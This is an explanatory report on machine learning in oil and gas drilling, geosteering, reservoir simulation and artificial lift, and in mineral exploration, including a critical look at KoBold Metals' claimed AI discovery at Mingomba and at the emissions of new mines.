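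Suppose a drill bit 21.6 centimetres across, with an area of 0.0366 square metres, presses on the rock with 130,000 newtons, turns twice a second with a torque of 8,000 newton-metres, and drills 60 metres an hour. Pushing takes about 4 million joules per cubic metre of rock and turning about 165 million. The sum of the two is the mechanical specific energy (MSE). If the drilling rate falls to 30 metres an hour while the other values stay the same, the MSE almost doubles. The rock may have become harder, or the bit may be worn or vibrating, which diverts energy from cutting.

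*H&P set to launch ROP optimizer combining machine learning with physics-based modeling* (Whitfield, 2026) describes a system from the drilling contractor H&P that uses a machine-learning model to predict the rate of penetration (ROP) from the drilling settings and recent conditions in the well. Engineers train the model on finished wells nearby (offset wells), then update it with readings from the current well. A separate physics model calculates which rotation speeds would make the pipe resonate, and the software excludes them. It then searches the remaining combinations of settings, within the driller's limits, for the highest predicted ROP. At set intervals, for example every 10 feet, it sends new settings to the autodriller, the rig's automatic control for the bit. The driller can take over at any time.

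The main unknown in drilling is the rock ahead of the bit. *Machine-learning AI enhances Permian basin drilling*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes an earlier system whose rock-type sensor sat about 30 feet behind the bit. The model therefore used the mechanical specific energy (MSE) over the previous 10 feet as a proxy for the hardness of the rock.

### Results of the drilling trials

H&P tested its software on a 7,000-foot horizontal section in South Texas, where the software controlled 97% of the drilling. The two comparison wells were a good match because they were on the same pad (a shared drilling site), went through the same formation and used the same design of bottom-hole assembly (the bit and the tools just above it).

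Nye, Mejia and colleagues (2025) report a similar trial of software from their employer, Enovate Ai, in *Real-Time AI Integration for Predictive Drilling Optimization Using Offset Well Data*. *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, covers a 12-well campaign by the oilfield services company SLB. After the first two wells, SLB challenged its human operators to beat the autonomous system. The largest set of results comes from the software company Corva, whose employee Fox (2026) reports them in *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation*.

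| Source | Wells drilled with the software | Comparison | Increase in ROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfield (H&P) | 1 | 2 wells on the same pad | 26% |
| Nye and colleagues (Enovate Ai) | 1 | 2 offset wells | 32% in one formation |
| Oil & Gas Journal (one Permian operator) | 1 | 3 wells within five miles | 31% |
| JPT (SLB) | Part of a 12-well campaign | Average manual drilling | 48% |
| Fox (Corva) | More than 310 | Manual control of the autodriller | 10–15% |

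Some of these figures are unreliable even as descriptions of their own trials. The 31% in the third row is for a well that averaged 374 feet an hour, which is 52% faster than the 246 its neighbours averaged. Nye and colleagues report a 30% increase in drilling efficiency in their abstract but 20% in their results. SLB's gain was about half as large, at 25%, when compared with operators who received the software's advice but kept control themselves.

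The result based on the most wells is also the smallest. Hart Energy's *Nabors, Corva Predictive Drilling Ups Lateral Drilling ROP 36%* reports that early deployments of the same Corva product increased the rate of penetration by about 36%, more than double the later figure. The first customers may have had the most room for improvement, and a small sample is more likely to produce an extreme average.

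Like faster fault tracing, a higher ROP speeds up only part of the job. Suppose a well takes 20 days, and crews spend 8 of them cutting rock and the other 12 pulling pipe out of the hole to change tools, lining the hole with steel casing, cementing it and waiting. Drilling 25% faster shortens the 8 days to 8/1.25 = 6.4 days, which saves 1.6 days, or 8% of the well time. Even a bit that cut instantly would save only 40%. Software can save more if it also makes equipment last longer. Avoiding a one-day tool change would raise the saving to 2.6 days, or 13%. Fox reports 35–50% fewer runs of the bottom-hole assembly, which could save as much time as the faster cutting.

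### Why comparisons with earlier wells mislead

Crews get faster with practice, so the newest well is often the fastest whether or not it used new software. *Drilling Down the Bakken Learning Curve* (Redlinger, 2015) analysed 4,404 horizontal wells drilled in the Bakken shale of North Dakota between 2005 and 2014. Each doubling of a rig's experience cut the time to drill a well by 5%, while doubling the gap between two wells made the second one 1.5% slower. A typical rig drilled eight wells a year, and Redlinger estimates that its drilling time fell by 11% over its first year, more than the 8% saving in the example above. *Learning by Drilling* (Kellogg, 2009) found that an oil company and its drilling contractor also become more productive as they work together. A fair comparison therefore needs crews with similar experience of the area and of working together.

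Training and equipment can matter more than any of the software in the table. Texas A&M University's *Geothermal drilling successes offer potential gain for petroleum industry* (2022) describes three wells that different teams drilled through hard granite at one research site in the United States. Two teams received training in the physics of cutting rock and daily help with whatever was slowing them down. The trained team on the third well, which was vertical, took half as long as the untrained team on the second, also vertical. The article mentions no machine learning. World Oil (2005) reported that typical drilling times for one class of wells in the southern United States fell from 27 days to 21 between 2002 and 2004, which it attributed mainly to better bits and more powerful hydraulics.

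A company that installs software often makes such changes at the same time. Fox says that to automate the response to vibration, a company has to agree on one exact procedure, where previously each rig had its own. In many deployments, this standardisation was worth as much as the automation. A before-and-after comparison includes both gains in the software's measured effect.

Differences in rock are the hardest to remove. Redlinger's wells averaged 830 feet a day with a standard deviation of 293, or 35% of the average. Wells on one pad vary much less, but suppose their speeds have a standard deviation of 15%. If a company drills one well with software that has no effect and compares it with the average of two others, it will see a gain of 20% or more about one time in seven. Twenty such trials would produce about three apparent successes, and vendors have little reason to publish the seventeen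 failures. A company may also try new software after an unusually slow well, when the next well would probably have been faster without it.

Switching the software on and off within one well avoids many of these problems, because the crew, bit and location stay the same. In the Permian team's small test, the driller ignored the recommendations for the first few stands (lengths of joined pipe, roughly 90 feet each), then followed them for the next two and drilled those 19% faster. But two stands cover only about 200 feet, and the rock may have been softer there. A stronger trial would cover several wells, with the software switched on or off at random before each stand. To measure effects that build up slowly, such as wear on the bit, a company would also need to assign whole wells at random.

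### Steering through a thin layer

A horizontal well may run for two or three kilometres through a tilted and broken layer of rock only a few metres thick. Geosteering means adjusting the well's path during drilling to keep it in that layer. Specialists usually do this by comparing readings from sensors near the bit with records from an older well, then updating their interpretation of the rock.

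Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty*, automate both the picture and the decision. For the picture, they use a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses about the depth and tilt of the target layer. The sensor measures natural gamma radiation, which differs between rock types. For each guess, the program shifts the record from the older well to fit and compares it with the new readings. It then updates the weight of the guess:

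new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the reading if the guess is right

Suppose the program has two guesses with equal weight, one that the layer is flat and one that it dips. If the latest reading is three times as likely with a dipping layer as with a flat one, the weights become 75% for dipping and 25% for flat. There are no readings from ahead of the bit, so the guesses grow further apart with distance.

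The best turn for the next few metres may be a poor one overall, since the pipe can bend only gradually. Djecta and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program drills many simulated wells and learns from a score at each step. The score drops as the well moves away from the middle of the layer, and drops sharply if it leaves the layer. A network estimates Q(x, a), the total score to expect after making turn a in situation x. After each simulated step, training moves that estimate closer to

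r + γ · max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the score for the step, x′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over every possible next turn a′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later steps count. With γ at 0, the program would consider only the next step. During real drilling, the program would pick the turn with the highest Q.

Looking ahead seems worthwhile, at least in simulations. Djecta and colleagues cite earlier work by Kullawan and others in which looking ahead raised the value of a well by up to 31% over a step-by-step method. In *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making in Geosteering*, Muhammad, Alyaev and Bratvold (2023) showed on two simulated cases that a trained network did about as well as this look-ahead method. The network took only milliseconds to choose a turn, and developers can retrain it for new conditions without redesigning the method.

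Muhammad, Cheraghi and colleagues make the clearest comparison with people in *Geosteering Robot Powered by Multiple Probabilistic Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence*. They modelled their test on the Geosteering World Cup, a contest for specialists, and ran their program 1,000 times. In the median run, 77.3% of the well was in the reservoir, which would have placed the program in the top 14% of the human experts. Its best run beat all of them, but that result means less because the program had 1,000 attempts. Djecta and colleagues point out that the measurements in this test contained no noise.

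Djecta and colleagues' own 2026 tests added realistic noise and ran in an industrial simulator. Of the three decision methods, the one with the highest median score also steered more smoothly. Its average jerk, a measure of how abruptly the curve of the well changes, was 0.80, compared with 1.38 for a simpler network and 1.32 for a method that doesn't learn. Smooth paths put less strain on the tools. The team did not compare these methods with human specialists, and they acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested automated geosteering on synthetic cases.

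In *Field Validation of an Automated Geosteering Algorithm in the Haynesville Shale* (2022), Heintzelman, Willerth and colleagues ran an automated interpreter alongside human geosteerers on real wells. The two agreed almost completely on which layers the wells had passed through, although experts had to correct a few unrealistic stretches. This agreement is good evidence that the software could let one specialist supervise more rigs, which was the aim, but not that it would place a well better than a specialist. *ExxonMobil and Halliburton achieve world’s first fully closed-loop automated geological well placement* (Oilfield Technology, March 2026) reports, from the companies' own account, that they went further off Guyana by linking the interpretation of the rock directly to automated control of the rig.

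### Fast substitutes for reservoir simulators

Once a field has wells, engineers use the reservoir model to plan further drilling and injection. Each simulation with the model can take hours or days on a cluster of processors. According to *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026), tasks such as testing many possible versions of the rock need 1,000 to 100,000 simulations. At five hours each, 10,000 simulations would keep one cluster busy for almost six years.

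A surrogate model is a network that imitates the simulator. Developers run the simulator on a few hundred or a few thousand versions of the reservoir, then train the network to predict the resulting pressures and fluid movements from the rock properties and well positions. If the trained network takes five seconds per run, the 10,000 runs take about 14 hours, plus the time for the training simulations. When training many recent surrogates, developers also penalize predictions that break the equations of fluid flow, for example by creating oil from nothing.

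The main use is history matching, which means adjusting the reservoir model until its simulated output fits what the wells have actually produced. As in seismic inversion, many different models can fit about equally well, so engineers look for a range of plausible ones using Bayes' rule:

p(m | d) ∝ p(d | m) · p(m)

Here p(m) is how plausible the model m was on geological grounds before the data were considered, p(d | m) is how likely the recorded data d would be if m were right, and p(m | d) is how plausible m is given the data. Calculating p(d | m) requires simulating each m, which the surrogate does quickly.

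Alpak (2026), in *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates*, tested a neural network surrogate on an artificial reservoir with 100,188 cells, two producing wells and one water injector. Combining the production record with repeated seismic surveys narrowed down the reservoir model better than the production record alone. The surrogate predicts each time step from the last, so its errors can accumulate, as they did in the learned seismic simulators that Stitt and colleagues tested. Alpak reduced this problem by training the network on its own earlier predictions. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes a surrogate for a model of a real field, Norne, which is a faulted field in the Norwegian Sea with 35 wells.

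With a fast surrogate model, engineers can also compare thousands of possible positions for new wells, or let a reinforcement-learning program plan a whole field. Muhammad and colleagues (2023) list studies that used such programs to choose water injection rates, valve settings and development plans. A search through thousands of plans tends to find the ones whose output the surrogate overestimates. Checking the best candidates in the full simulator catches the surrogate's errors, but not mistakes in the reservoir model. The real test is to drill the wells, but a company can't develop the same field twice to compare plans.

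### Artificial lift

The best field evidence on production concerns artificial lift, the equipment that brings oil to the surface when reservoir pressure is too low to do so. In gas lift, a compressor sends gas down the well, where it mixes with the oil and water and makes them lighter. This lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, so more fluid flows in from the rock. Above a certain injection rate, extra gas causes so much friction in the pipe that output falls. The best rate differs between wells and changes as they age.

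*A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (Miao, Vendetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil searches for the best gas injection rates for wells in the Bakken. A model predicts each well's output for the coming week from the previous three weeks' data, the well's age and dimensions, and the gas injection rate. Engineers run the model with many gas rates to get a curve of output against gas rate for each well. An optimiser then divides the available gas among the wells that share a compressor to maximise their total output.

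ExxonMobil tried this on about 30 wells, and output rose by more than 5% on average. It then extended the system to more than 200 wells and adjusted more than 50 of them, which raised their output by about 7% on average. The system's results showed that 84% of wells were already so close to their best rate that a change wasn't worth the risk of disrupting the compressors. If all the wells produced the same amount, a 7% gain from 50 of 200 wells would raise the group's total output by only 1.75%.

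Miao and colleagues report no control group of wells that ExxonMobil left alone. The training data are also a problem, because engineers chose the past gas rates based on how each well was behaving. If they tended to give more gas to struggling wells, the model could learn to associate more gas with low output. Deliberately changing the gas rate and measuring the response avoids this problem, and ExxonMobil has a system in the Permian Basin that does this by remote control. JPT's *Artificial Lift-2025* (2025) reports a gain of about 2% across more than 1,300 wells, as well as 2–4% for software that sets the speed of electric pumps at Vital Energy.

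Output from a shale well normally declines, so comparing it before and after a change can hide a real gain. If a well would have dropped from 100 barrels a day to 97 but stays at 100, the gain is 3 barrels a day, not zero. Croce, Zalavadia and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot Test for Continuous Production Optimization Using a Digital Solution*, allowed for this by comparing actual output with a forecast of what each well would have produced without the change. All but one of them work for Xecta, which makes the software, and the other works for the oil company BPX. The pilot covered 441 Permian wells:

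| Change | Extent | Effect on oil output |
|---|---|---|
| More lift gas (about 29% more) | 31 changes | +4% |
| Less lift gas | 18 changes | None |
| Faster electric pump | 5 wells | +7% |
| Slower electric pump | 3 wells | +3.5% |

Croce and colleagues put the average gain at 6% for wells where engineers adopted the recommendations, but weighting each result in the table by its number of changes or wells gives about 3%. Only 50 of the 441 wells were changed. Engineers rejected many recommendations, most often because they disagreed on technical grounds, but also because the compressors had no spare capacity or the data were poor. The changed wells were therefore the ones where experienced engineers already expected a benefit, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a company followed every recommendation.

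Gas lift software can also save gas without raising output. In *Closed-loop optimization improves Permian gas lift*, Ogden-Swift and Oram tested their own company's software on five wells for several weeks, and lift gas use fell by 44%. They infer that production was at its maximum but give no figure for the change in oil output.

### Faster output and total recovery

Faster drilling adds to total production only if the company spends the savings on more wells, or if wells that were too expensive become worth drilling. Geosteering and better well placement can add oil directly, because a well that stays in the reservoir, or taps a pocket that other wells missed, may produce oil that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. But if a neighbouring well would have drained the same rock later, part of the gain is oil produced earlier, not additional oil.

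The same question of timing applies to artificial lift. Suppose a well starts at 100 barrels a day, declines at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and is shut when output falls to 10 barrels a day. Its total production is 365 × (starting rate − final rate) / decline rate. Better settings might raise output by 5% for the rest of the well's life, or they might only bring the same oil up sooner, in which case the decline also becomes 5% faster.

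| Case | Starting rate (barrels a day) | Decline per year | Final rate (barrels a day) | Total (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 20% | 10 | 164,000 |
| Lasting increase | 105 | 20% | 10 | 173,000 |
| Same oil, sooner | 105 | 21% | 10 | 165,000 |
| Lower running costs | 100 | 20% | 8 | 168,000 |

The lasting increase adds 5.6% to total production, compared with 0.5% for the faster decline. Both look like a 5% gain in the first few weeks, and after a year the two wells' daily output still differs by only 1%. The gas lift trial by Croce and colleagues lasted three months, which is too short to distinguish the two cases. The last row shows that cutting costs alone can also raise recovery, because a well that is cheaper to run stays profitable for longer.

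## Mineral prospecting: predictive maps, the discovery record and the emissions of new mines

Mineral exploration companies use machine learning mainly to choose which ground to explore and where to drill the next hole. The best known of these companies is KoBold Metals, a Californian firm whose backers include Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy Ventures. Earlier owners found and measured the huge copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia, although news stories credit KoBold's software with the discovery. Mingomba is therefore weaker evidence for AI discovery than the publicity suggests.

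Mineral exploration also affects emissions differently from oil and gas exploration. Copper and lithium are used in electric cars, so a new mine may help lower emissions elsewhere, although its own machinery adds to them.

### How a prospectivity map works

To make a prospectivity map, geologists divide a region into cells and combine layers of evidence about each one, such as its rock type, magnetic field and distance to the nearest fault. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (2026), a study of a copper prospect in the Rudny Altai in Central Asia, distinguishes the knowledge-driven approach, in which experts set the rules for combining the layers, from the data-driven approach, in which a program learns the rules from known deposits.

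A simple data-driven map compares how common a clue is near known deposits and elsewhere. Suppose 60% of a region's known copper deposits lie within a kilometre of a fault, but only 20% of barren ground does. Being near a fault then multiplies the odds of a deposit by 3. If a magnetic anomaly multiplies them by 4, and the two clues are independent, a cell with both has 12 times the usual odds. Clues often aren't independent. Here, the fault may have caused the anomaly. A neural network can learn how clues interact, for example that an anomaly matters only in certain rocks. According to *QueryPlot* (2026), researchers now commonly train image-recognition networks to turn the stacked map layers into a score for every location, and several teams have done so for tungsten in southern China.

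Predictive mineral maps are hard to train because good labels are scarce. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) notes that a typical dataset has only hundreds or thousands of samples, most of them taken close to places that companies had already explored. Almost none of the negatives are confirmed, since a drill hole that finds no ore rules it out only along the hole's own path. If developers label every unexplored cell as barren, they train the network to give low scores to some undiscovered deposits.

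*GeoCFM* (2026) uses no negative examples. Its network learns to move randomly scattered points on a map towards known deposits, using the geological layers. In a new area, the trained network scatters and moves points many times. Places where points repeatedly land are promising, while a wide scatter means that the data fit many possible locations. The method beat a range of alternatives on all five measures in the study, including on US government data with separate training and test areas.

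Known deposits are also a biased sample. National Geographic quotes David Broughton, a geologist who advises KoBold, as saying that the ores mined in Zambia today were sticking out of the ground or just below it when people found them. A network trained on such deposits may learn to recognize shallow ore, but companies increasingly need to find deep ore.

### Why random test sets inflate scores

Neighbouring cells look alike, as neighbouring slices of a seismic survey do, so testing a prospectivity model on randomly chosen cells can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a deposit one kilometre square covers 100 cells, each 100 metres wide. If a developer puts a random 20% of all cells in the test set, about 80 of the deposit's cells will be used for training and 20 for testing. The chance that a test cell in the middle of the deposit has no training cell among its eight neighbours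 is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. A network could score very well by matching test cells to similar training cells, without learning anything that would help it find another deposit.

The remedy is to keep whole areas out of training. *Masked Mineral Modeling* (2025), which predicts mineral resources across the United States by filling in hidden parts of a map, used separate regions for training, validation and testing in one set of experiments. Such tests are closer to what an exploration company needs, but they are harder because mineral models, like seismic networks, do worse on unfamiliar geology.

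Test results also depend on the choice of negatives, the map cells treated as barren. *Korzhinskii-Net* (2026) tested a network on six Russian ore provinces and took its negatives from a ring around known deposits. The ring leaves out cells just outside a deposit, which look so much like those inside it that calling them barren would distort the test, and very distant cells, which would be too easy to reject. The study built its layers from free public databases, including OpenStreetMap. If such a layer contains roads or quarries, a network may learn to recognise existing mines rather than the geology that produces deposits.

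### Why most flagged ground is barren

Even a good map flags mostly barren ground, because deposits are rare. Suppose a region has a million cells and one in 1,000 holds a deposit. A model that flags 90% of the cells with deposits (its sensitivity) and 5% of the barren ones (its false-positive rate) would flag 900 cells with deposits and 49,950 barren ones.

| | Deposit | No deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
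| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged cells, or about 1.8%, hold a deposit, but this is about 18 times the 0.1% chance for a random cell. The company can ignore 95% of the region and miss only a tenth of the deposits. It still has to check about 56 flagged cells for each one that holds a deposit, so it will usually do cheaper surveys before it drills.

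Reducing false positives helps far more than finding the last few deposits. If the sensitivity rises from 90% to 99%, the share of flagged cells with ore barely changes, from 1.8% to 1.9%. If the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, the share rises to 8.3%. A follow-up survey as accurate as the original map, with errors independent of the map's, would raise the share to about 24% among cells flagged by both. In practice the errors would overlap, since the same body of magnetic but barren rock might cause a false positive in both.

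A test set with a high share of deposits can therefore make a model look much better than it would in the field. In the Russian provinces, known deposits made up between 4% and 32% of the cells in the test grids. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, 43% of the cells flagged by the model in the table would hold ore if deposits made up 4% of the grid, and 89% would if they made up 32%. In a region where one cell in 1,000 holds ore, the figure would be 1.8%.

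### Choosing the next drill hole

A drill hole is worth its cost only if the result might change what the company does. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is the expected payoff from deciding after the result, minus the expected payoff from deciding now:

value of information = E_d[max_a E(V | a, d)] − max_a E(V | a)

Here V is the payoff, a is an action such as continuing or abandoning the prospect, and d is the result of drilling the hole. The outer average, E_d, is over all possible results.

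Suppose a full drilling programme costs $30 million and a prospect has a 10% chance of holding a deposit worth $200 million. The programme would lose $10 million on average, so the company should abandon the prospect, for a payoff of zero. But a single test hole would find altered rock 80% of the time if the deposit exists, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The hole has a 17% chance of finding altered rock, which would raise the chance of a deposit to 47%. The company would run the full programme if the hole found altered rock and abandon the prospect if it didn't. The expected payoff becomes 0.08 × $200 million − 0.17 × $30 million = $10.9 million, so the company should drill the test hole if it costs less than that.

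If the prospect instead starts with a 50% chance of a deposit, the same hole is worth nothing, because the company would go ahead with the full programme whatever the result. The programme would make $70 million on average without the hole, and even a bad result would leave an 18% chance of a deposit, which is still high enough to justify the programme.

Planning several holes is much harder, because the best place for the second depends on what the first one finds. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order 10 holes from 100 possible sites. John Mern and Jef Caers of Stanford University treated this as a problem of planning under uncertainty and built the Intelligent Prospector, a program that searches likely sequences without trying them all. In *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*, Caers describes how the method worked on KoBold's ground in Zambia. Geologists proposed several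 explanations of how faults and fluids had formed the ore. The team used these to produce tens of thousands of 3D models of the deposit, and the program chose the holes that would most reduce uncertainty about the ore's grade and thickness and about which explanation was right. Mining companies more often drill on a regular grid.

Caers reports that this drilling confidently appraised the high-grade part of the deposit in about eight months. That is plausible, but Caers helped to develop the method and gives no comparison with a grid drilled in similar rock. The program also depends on the experts' explanations of the geology. If none of them is correct, it may choose holes that answer the wrong question. A hole that greatly reduces uncertainty about the ore may still have little value of information if the company would build the mine anyway.

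### Government data and larger tests

Much of the data for prospectivity maps comes from governments. The US Geological Survey's Earth MRI programme, which supplied the American data for *GeoCFM*, pays for new airborne surveys, geological mapping and chemical sampling in areas that may hold critical minerals. The Survey has also worked with DARPA, the US military research agency, on software that reads old maps and reports to speed up its mineral assessments. In Zambia, KoBold Metals helped the mines ministry launch a digital archive of geological records. These programmes may matter as much as better models, since a new survey can show things that no model could infer from the old data. Public records also let competitors test a company's claims.

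*MineTRACE* (2026) combines large collections of public data in a map that users can query in ordinary language. Its developers evaluated it on about 9.35 million chemical assays and 3,420 known mineral sites for eight commodities. It scores areas using an explicit tree of expert rules, so a geologist can check why an area ranks highly. But ranking known sites well shows only that the rules fit past discoveries.

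Scale is another limit. *Masked Mineral Modeling* displays its national predictions in squares five miles across. Each square covers about 65 square kilometres, so a deposit a kilometre across would fill little more than 1% of it. A correct prediction at that scale would help a government decide where to fly its next survey but would be too coarse to give a company a drilling target.

As with oil prospects, the most convincing evidence would be a list of targets published in advance, with the result of every hole drilled. KoBold, a private company, does not publish one. It had nearly 60 exploration projects on three continents in 2026, and a success rate would have to include all of them.

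### What earlier owners knew about Mingomba

Mingomba lies deep under the Zambian Copperbelt, between the Konkola and Lubambe mines. Geologists had drilled near it since the 1950s, according to Caers. Lester's *Mingomba* traces the later owners. The South African company Anglovaal drilled into the area in the late 1990s. African Rainbow Minerals then took over the area and developed the neighbouring Lubambe mine with the Brazilian company Vale. The private-equity firm EMR Capital bought both companies' stakes in 2017, when the deposit was called the Lubambe Extension Project.

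ARM already had an official estimate of the resource in 2013. Mining Weekly's *‘Promising’ copper growth in offing* quotes its chief executive on a "signed-off resource" of 105 million tonnes at 3.66% copper, with six rigs drilling for more. Engineering News' *Feasibility study to be completed by year-end* reports that ARM and Vale were planning a feasibility study of the area.

The estimate grew as drilling continued. It was 206 million tonnes before 2019, and four deep holes in 2019–20 added another 41 million, according to a geological database entry that a user called Refresher (2024) copied to an investors' forum. The total, 247 million tonnes, appears in ZCCM-IH's *Lubambe Copper Mines Limited Extract from 2023 Annual Report*. ZCCM-IH, the Zambian state-controlled company that owns 20% of the project, reproduces on its page a January 2021 article that attributes the figure, at a grade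 of 3.64%, to a July 2020 concept study.

KoBold agreed to buy into the project in December 2022. In its announcement, which TechTrends' *Kobold Investing $150 Million To Explore Zambian Copper Using AI* reproduces, KoBold gave the same tonnage and grade as the result of exploration "to date" and spoke of finding more copper "beyond the 9 million tonnes found already".

| Date | Ore (million tonnes) | Copper grade | Copper in the ore (million tonnes) | Source |
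|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 105 | 3.66% | 3.8 | Mining Weekly |
| Before 2019 | 206 | 3.69% | 7.6 | Refresher |
| July 2020 | 247 | 3.64% | 9.0 | ZCCM-IH |
| December 2022, KoBold's announcement | 247 | 3.64% | 9.0 | TechTrends |

The sources differ on some details. The grades in the forum post would average about 3.8% across the full 247 million tonnes, slightly above the official figure. Mining Weekly's *Lubambe Copper advancing new Zambian copper mine*, from October 2020, gives 135 million tonnes of ore and 8.5 million tonnes of copper at 3.65%. That much copper at that grade would need about 233 million tonnes of ore, so the 135 is probably a misprint for 235. Lester describes the 247 million tonnes as KoBold's internal estimate, but KoBold was repeating a figure from more than two years before its purchase.

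The price also shows that KoBold was buying a known resource. ZCCM-IH's *KoBold Metals commits $150m investment in Zambia copper mine* (2022) reports that $115 million went to the owners of the Lubambe mine and $35 million to exploration. A company relying on its software to find copper in unexplored ground would not normally pay $115 million before drilling.

### What KoBold added

The claim of a discovery came later. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that KoBold had discovered a massive deposit, which KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, compared to the very rich Kakula mine in Congo. That July, The Japan Times (2024) ran a New York Times story in which KoBold's data specialists in California "watched a subterranean fortune come into focus". *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine* (Hill, 2026) also places the discovery after KoBold acquired the project. In July 2026, a consultant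 at the accounting firm PwC was still citing the discovery as a success for AI exploration (Mining Weekly, *KoBold Metals News*).

KoBold clearly added drilling. Equity Axis, a financial news service, reports from ZCCM-IH's 2025 results that the project had drilled 147,275 metres since 2023, enough for about 80 holes of 1,800 metres each, plus three pilot holes for shafts. Closely spaced holes show whether rich ore continues between earlier holes, which a company has to know before it designs a mine. KoBold is also aiming for higher output, about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year. In 2020 the owners intended to produce 90,000 tonnes a year at first and 160,000 later.

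The software's contribution to this is much harder to determine. The four deep holes of 2019–20 had each added about 10 million tonnes of ore without KoBold's tools, and the deposit was still open in several directions. Almost any competent company that drilled another 147 kilometres would have learned a great deal. The software may have helped KoBold reach the same confidence with fewer holes or find the richest parts sooner, but testing this would require comparing its drilling plan with a conventional one on the same ground.

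ZCCM-IH scheduled a new mineral resource estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Comparing it with the 2020 estimate of 247 million tonnes would show how much the resource had changed under KoBold. The comparison should also show how much ore had moved from the inferred class to the more reliable indicated and measured classes, which would be the better measure of what the drilling achieved.

KoBold and ZCCM-IH broke ground at Mingomba on 29 April 2026. KoBold Metals' *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* reports an investment of over $2 billion, with the first copper expected in the early 2030s. KoBold was applying for permits in March and did not expect to start sinking the shaft until early 2027, according to *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*. Hill notes that construction began before the engineering studies were complete, that the ore is about 1,700 metres down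 in one of the wettest mining districts in the world, and that KoBold has never built a mine.

KoBold contrasts its schedule with the 15 years or more that similar projects usually take. Production in the early 2030s would be quick if counted from the 2022 purchase, at eight to ten years. But the total is closer to 20 years counting from the resource estimate signed off in 2013, and more than 30 counting from the drilling of the 1990s. The previous owners planned to start production around 2028, earlier than KoBold does now. Their schedule may have been optimistic, and their mine would have been smaller, but so far there is no sign that AI has brought Mingomba's copper to market sooner.

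### Congo, Burundi and other AI explorers

KoBold's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could be a better test because it includes a search for new lithium. The company signed a preliminary exploration agreement with the government in July 2025 (SMM, *KoBold Signs Exploration Agreement in Congo*, 2025) and has since obtained several permits for lithium and other battery metals (Adejumobi, *KoBold Metals eyes early-2030s copper output in Zambia’s $2.5 billion project*). By October 2026 its geologists were working in the bush with high-precision GPS units and tablets connected to an AI system, and the search also uses drilling records from the colonial period (Whitehead, *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*, 2026). Using AI on these old records is sensible because companies that drilled for tin decades ago had little reason to look for lithium, and software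 can read thousands of scanned pages far faster than a geologist can.

KoBold also tried to acquire Manono, a lithium deposit in south-eastern Congo that others had already found. Companies mined tin there in the colonial period, and the Australian company AVZ later measured a huge lithium resource. A March 2025 headline about KoBold's interest, on Mining Journal's *KoBold Metals* page, describes the fight over the deposit's ownership as messy. By July 2026 the Chinese company Zijin had reportedly begun to export lithium concentrate from Manono. The deposit's location was already known, so ownership and politics decided who would mine it.

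KoBold's latest deal also involves a known deposit. In December 2026 the company agreed to form a joint venture with Lifezone Metals on the Musongati nickel project in Burundi (Mishra, 2026, *Lifezone and KoBold agree to explore Musongati project in Burundi*). Geologists have known of the nickel there since the 1970s. Buying into known deposits may be a good business, and better planning of drill holes could make them worth more, but it is different from finding ore where nobody had looked.

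Other explorers have run smaller but more direct tests. Earth AI, which drills targets chosen by its own software, has reported palladium and nickel in drill core from the Fontenoy project in New South Wales, Australia. Finding metal in a few holes is promising but does not yet establish a mineral resource.

An older case closely resembles Mingomba. *Recognition of a Hidden Mineral Deposit by an Artificial Intelligence Program* (Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart, 1982) describes PROSPECTOR, a system of rules that researchers at SRI International wrote from interviews with geologists. A mining company had already found and drilled part of a molybdenum deposit at Mount Tolman in Washington State. The program mapped where more ore was likely to be, and drilling confirmed another, hidden part of the deposit. Nobody has built a mine there.

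### Emissions from mining copper and lithium

Most published life-cycle estimates for refined copper are between 3 and 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of metal, though individual mines vary widely. (CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect.) As ore grade falls, a mine uses more diesel and electricity per tonne of copper because it has to move and grind more ore.

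According to KoBold's 2022 announcement, copper deposits under development have an average grade of 0.39%, compared with 3.64% at Mingomba. Suppose a plant recovers 90% of the copper and uses 25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to process each tonne of ore, and its electricity causes 0.5 kilograms of CO2 emissions per kWh.

| For each tonne of copper | Ore at 0.39% | Ore at 3.64% |
|---|---|---|
| Ore to process | 285 tonnes | 31 tonnes |
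| Electricity for processing | 7,100 kWh | 760 kWh |
| CO2 from that electricity | 3.6 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes |

A rich deposit therefore saves a lot of energy, but lifting ore and pumping water from a deep, wet mine reduce the saving. Lifting 31 tonnes of ore 1,700 metres takes about 190 kWh at 75% efficiency. If the mine also had to pump out 100,000 cubic metres of water a day from that depth, this would add roughly 750 kWh per tonne of copper at an output of 300,000 tonnes a year. Including processing, the total would be about 1,700 kWh, still a quarter of what processing alone takes for the low-grade ore. The comparison leaves out ventilation and cooling in the deep mine, haulage in the shallow one, and smelting and refining, where emissions depend much less on the original grade.

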